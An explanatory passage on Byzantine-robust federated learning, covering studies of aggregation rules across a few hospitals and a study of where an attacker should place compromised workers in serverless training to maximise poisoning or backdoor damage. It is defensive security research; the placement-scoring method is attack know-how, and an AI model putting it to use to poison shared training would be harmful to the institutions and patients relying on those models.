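Grouping is workable at the fractions of malicious clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues expect, but useless at the fractions most attack papers assume. It also weakens privacy, because each sum the server receives covers ten updates instead of thousands.

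### Four to six hospitals

When only a few organizations train together, even one Byzantine member is a large fraction of the group, such as 25 per cent with four hospitals. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider false updates unlikely in this setting because the members are bound by contract and run professionally maintained software. In their test with 50 organizations, poisoned data from users had no effect even on plain averaging. But a miscalibrated scanner or a labelling mistake can produce wrong updates without any intent to do harm.

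Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight aggregation rules on three medical data sets, keeping the natural division of each data set between institutions. The tasks were predicting heart disease across four hospitals, predicting breast-cancer survival across six regions, and classifying skin lesions across six centres. Malkani carried out 54,214 training runs and tested every institution in turn as the attacker.

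Krum and Bulyan are unusable with four hospitals, because Krum needs at least five workers to tolerate one attacker and Bulyan needs seven. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the middle two, so it is identical to the median. If two of the four hospitals are Byzantine, no rule can help.

Weighting hospitals by their number of patients creates another problem. One skin centre holds 53.4 per cent of the images, so the weighted median always equals that centre's value. The other five centres have practically no influence, and if the large one is Byzantine, it controls the model.

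An attack by a large hospital harms the model directly and also deprives it of that hospital's honest data. Malkani separates the two effects by retraining the model without the hospital. The table shows the results when the largest skin centre attacks, in percentage points of balanced accuracy, which counts every class of lesion equally. The attack column averages several attacks but leaves out the small shift.

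| Rule | Loss from missing data | Further loss from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Median | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 9.1 | 2.3 |
| Centered clipping | 10.4 | 2.9 |
| Average, weighted by data | 15.9 | 17.6 |
| Median, weighted by data | 11.4 | 25.1 |
| Centered clipping, weighted by data | 15.6 | 16.1 |

Most of the loss under the unweighted robust rules would have occurred even if they had excluded the attacker completely, but without the comparison, the rules would seem to have failed.

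Robust rules also lower accuracy when nobody attacks. On the skin task, plain averaging reached 49.6 per cent, centered clipping 49.4, the median 44.3 and Krum 23.2. On the heart task, the unweighted robust rules reached 64.1 to 65.0 per cent under attack, averaged over attacks and attackers, while plain averaging reached 64.3. The robust rules gave no real advantage there against these attacks, though a hospital that sent a large enough vector could still ruin the plain average.

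Average accuracy hides some of the harm to individual hospitals. With four or six workers, the original small-shift formula gives z = 0, which means no attack, so Malkani also set z to 1. On the heart data, this was the mildest attack on average, yet with median aggregation it lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points. With plain averaging, the same attack barely changed that hospital's accuracy.

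Malkani used linear models and took the features of the skin images from a fixed pretrained network. Larger models might behave differently. The heart test set is also small, and one of the four hospitals contributes only 16 patients, so the figures for single hospitals are less reliable than one might expect from the large number of runs.

### The attacker's position in a network without a server

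Decentralized federated learning has no server. Each worker repeatedly averages its model with those of its neighbours in a communication network, so a false update needs several rounds to reach distant workers. In *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026) ask which workers an attacker should choose if it can compromise only a fixed number. Earlier studies placed attackers at random, by hand, or at the end of the list of workers.

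Their score measures how much weight honest workers give to Byzantine ones over T rounds. Let W be the matrix of weights, in which neighbours i and j give each other weight 1/(1 + max(dᵢ, dⱼ)), where dᵢ is worker i's number of neighbours, and each worker keeps the remaining weight for itself. Entry (i, k) of Wᵗ is the weight with which worker k's model reaches worker i after t rounds. The score adds these entries over all T rounds and all pairs of an honest worker i and a Byzantine worker k, then divides by the number of honest workers.

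In an example with five workers in a line, A to E, one worker is an attacker and all neighbours give each other a weight of one third. If the attacker is C, in the middle, its influence score is 0.17 after one round and 0.33 after two. If the attacker is A, at the end, the scores are 0.08 and 0.19. The attacker in the middle therefore has twice the influence of the one at the end after one round, but 1.7 times after two.

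The advantage keeps shrinking because repeated averaging spreads every model evenly through a connected network, so in the long run each attacker adds the same amount per round wherever it sits. Position therefore matters most when training is short relative to the time information takes to cross the network, or when the error fades on the way. In a test on a ring of workers, for example, a backdoor survived only a limited number of steps from its source.

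Calculating the score requires no training runs, which is useful because five attackers can be placed among 50 workers in about 2.1 million ways. The score assumes that the network is fixed, that the attacker knows all of it, and that every honest worker uses plain averaging. Gabrielli and Tolomei report that placements chosen with the score did high damage across six kinds of network, for both untargeted attacks and backdoors, and stayed effective when honest workers used robust rules. A defence tested against randomly placed attackers may therefore look strong partly because those attackers were poorly placed.
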